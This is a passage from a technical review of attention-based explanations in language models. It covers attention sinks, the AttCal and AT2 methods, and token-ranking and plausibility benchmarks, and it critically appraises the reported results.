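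Training a new classifier makes this test more lenient than the 2019 experiments, which left the output layer unchanged. The test resembles the experiments in which LSTM classifiers recovered most of their accuracy when trained with equal attention weights. The new classifier may rely on evidence that the original model did not use, so the result shows how much useful information remains without input-specific attention, but not that the attention was irrelevant to the original model's predictions.

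Hassid and colleagues suggest that constant attention matrices work so well because attention patterns often vary little from text to text, so averaging preserves them. In about 90% of the averaged matrices, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on the classification token or the separators. A heatmap from one of these heads would look much the same for any review, positive or negative.

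The models that performed best with ordinary attention also had the largest drops in performance without it. All six models were encoders with at most 24 layers, far smaller than today's large language models. If this trend holds for larger models, they may depend much more on input-specific attention.

### Attention sinks

Large language models also have heads that put most of their weight on tokens with little content, known as attention sinks. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2026) describes these as a small set of structurally prominent tokens that dominate the attention. The separators in BERT behave similarly. Brunner and colleagues cite an earlier gradient-based study, which concluded that attention to a separator generally does nothing.

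The layer's equation suggests how this works. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head cannot give every token zero weight. But if the separator's value vector is close to zero, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to x_i, and the residual connection carries the position's existing vector forward. Sun and Marasović cite a study by Kobayashi and others that multiplied the weights by the value vectors and measured the length of the result. By this measure, separators and punctuation contributed little despite their high weights.

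Attention sinks make erasure tests hard to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a separator whose value vector is zero, and 0.06 and 0.04 on two words. Setting the separator's weight to zero leaves the head's output unchanged. If we then renormalise the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did, they become 0.6 and 0.4, and the head's output grows tenfold. The separator therefore appears irrelevant without renormalisation and very important with it. Both results are correct, because the separator contributes no content but its weight controls how much the head contributes.

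High attention to punctuation can therefore mean different things in different models, and the weights alone don't show which meaning applies. In an LSTM, the hidden state at a full stop may encode the prediction for the whole review, as in the earlier example, whereas in a transformer, high attention to a full stop may mean that the head contributes almost nothing.

Liu treats sinks as a flaw to correct. His method, AttCal, deletes tokens with a probability given by their attention weights, measures how much the text's representation shifts, and trains the model to attend more to tokens whose deletion causes large shifts. It updates only the attention layers. In one AG News example, ordinary attention highlighted words like "in", "has" and "ever", and the model misclassified the text as "World". After retraining, the attention highlighted "Gunners", "Manchester" and "Liverpool".

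He reports higher accuracy for all seven language models tested. On SST-2, for example, Llama3-8B rose from 75.2% to 84.0% and Qwen3-8B from 86.3% to 87.2%. The evidence is weak, though. He claims a 15.8% improvement for Llama3-8B on SST-2, which does not match his own figures, and he gives AttCal's accuracy with RoBERTa on SST-2 as 91.3% in one table and 87.0% in another. The method also retrains the value vectors and output projections along with the queries and keys, so some of the gain could come from changing what a head passes on instead of where it attends.

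### Learning attributions from attention

If some heads track important words and others only attend to sinks, averaging all the heads mixes useful weights with useless ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* addresses this with a method called AT2, which learns how far to rely on each head. It scores a part s of the input, such as a sentence, by

score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h w_ℓh a_ℓh(s)

Here a_ℓh(s) is the total attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to s, averaged over the words of the response. To find the coefficients w_ℓh, AT2 deletes random parts of the input in a set of training examples and measures how the probability of the model's original response changes. It then chooses the coefficients that best predict these changes. Plain averaging is the special case where all coefficients are equal.

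Attention heads in the same model can give high weights to different parts of a text. For example, the language model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest of three field goals in a report on an American football game. Head 4 in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances in the report, while two other heads did so for apparently unrelated parts of the text.

The paper tests AT2 by deleting parts of the input. One test removes the highest-scoring parts and measures how far the probability of the response falls. Another deletes random sets of parts and checks whether the scores rank the resulting probabilities correctly. AT2 performed about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every new text, with a fraction of the computation. Simply averaging the attention weights, which was also tested for comparison, could be quite inaccurate. Removing the parts with low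 AT2 scores also improved answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset.

A head's attention weights can predict the effect of deleting a sentence even if replacing those weights would leave the response unchanged. AT2 only needs the weights that the model normally produces, so it can work even when alternative attention distributions exist. Its success therefore does not imply that its most useful heads cause the response.

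Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give a more direct comparison for text classification. They ranked the tokens for fine-tuned BERT classifiers in several ways, masked the top 10%, 20% and 50%, and measured how far the output for the predicted class fell. The table gives the sum of the three falls divided by five, so higher is better. SHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on many partly masked versions of the text.

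| Ranking of tokens | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention weighted by its gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Raw attention does better than chance, but weighting it by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, does much better. Serrano and Smith found the same ranking when they erased hidden states in their models. The ranking seems to carry over to BERT, even though this test masks words and combines attention from all layers. On IMDB, gradient-weighted attention also beats SHAP on this measure, but SHAP does better on a second measure, which tests whether the top tokens alone preserve the prediction.

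*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) tests plausibility instead. Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people would mark as the reasons for a label. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. Each of the 12 heads supplies two, one for attention from the classification token to that token and one for the opposite direction. For each of three datasets, he trained ExpNet on the other two and used F1 to score its choices against human annotations, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly. One of the datasets, HateXplain, contains hateful and offensive posts.

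| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, only attention from the classification token | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, only attention to the classification token | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

ExpNet has the highest F1 of all the methods compared, although a few gradient-based methods rank the words slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. On CoLA, random selection beats all twelve other existing methods, so the CoLA scores are weak evidence of which of those methods is better. The comparison also favours ExpNet because it can vary the number of words it highlights, while the others select a fixed number per dataset.

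The last row shows that a heatmap trained to match human judgement can be plausible without being faithful to the classifier's decision. On HateXplain, ExpNet agrees best with people when it uses only the attention from each word to the classification token in the last layer. Except for the classification token's attention to itself, these weights belong to the rows that the classifier ignores, so changing them could not alter the prediction. They can still carry information about which words are offensive, because BERT computes them from hidden states that contain this information.

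Finding out how far a language model's attention could move without changing its output would take something like the 2019 shuffling and search experiments. Deletion tests, agreement with people and gains in accuracy do not show this. Eggen and colleagues object to such experiments, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, because no trained model produces the altered weights. The objection is stronger for a transformer, because later layers have to process the altered hidden states. Without such experiments on a given language model, the 2019 results for LSTM classifiers are not a reliable guide to how freely its attention can vary.
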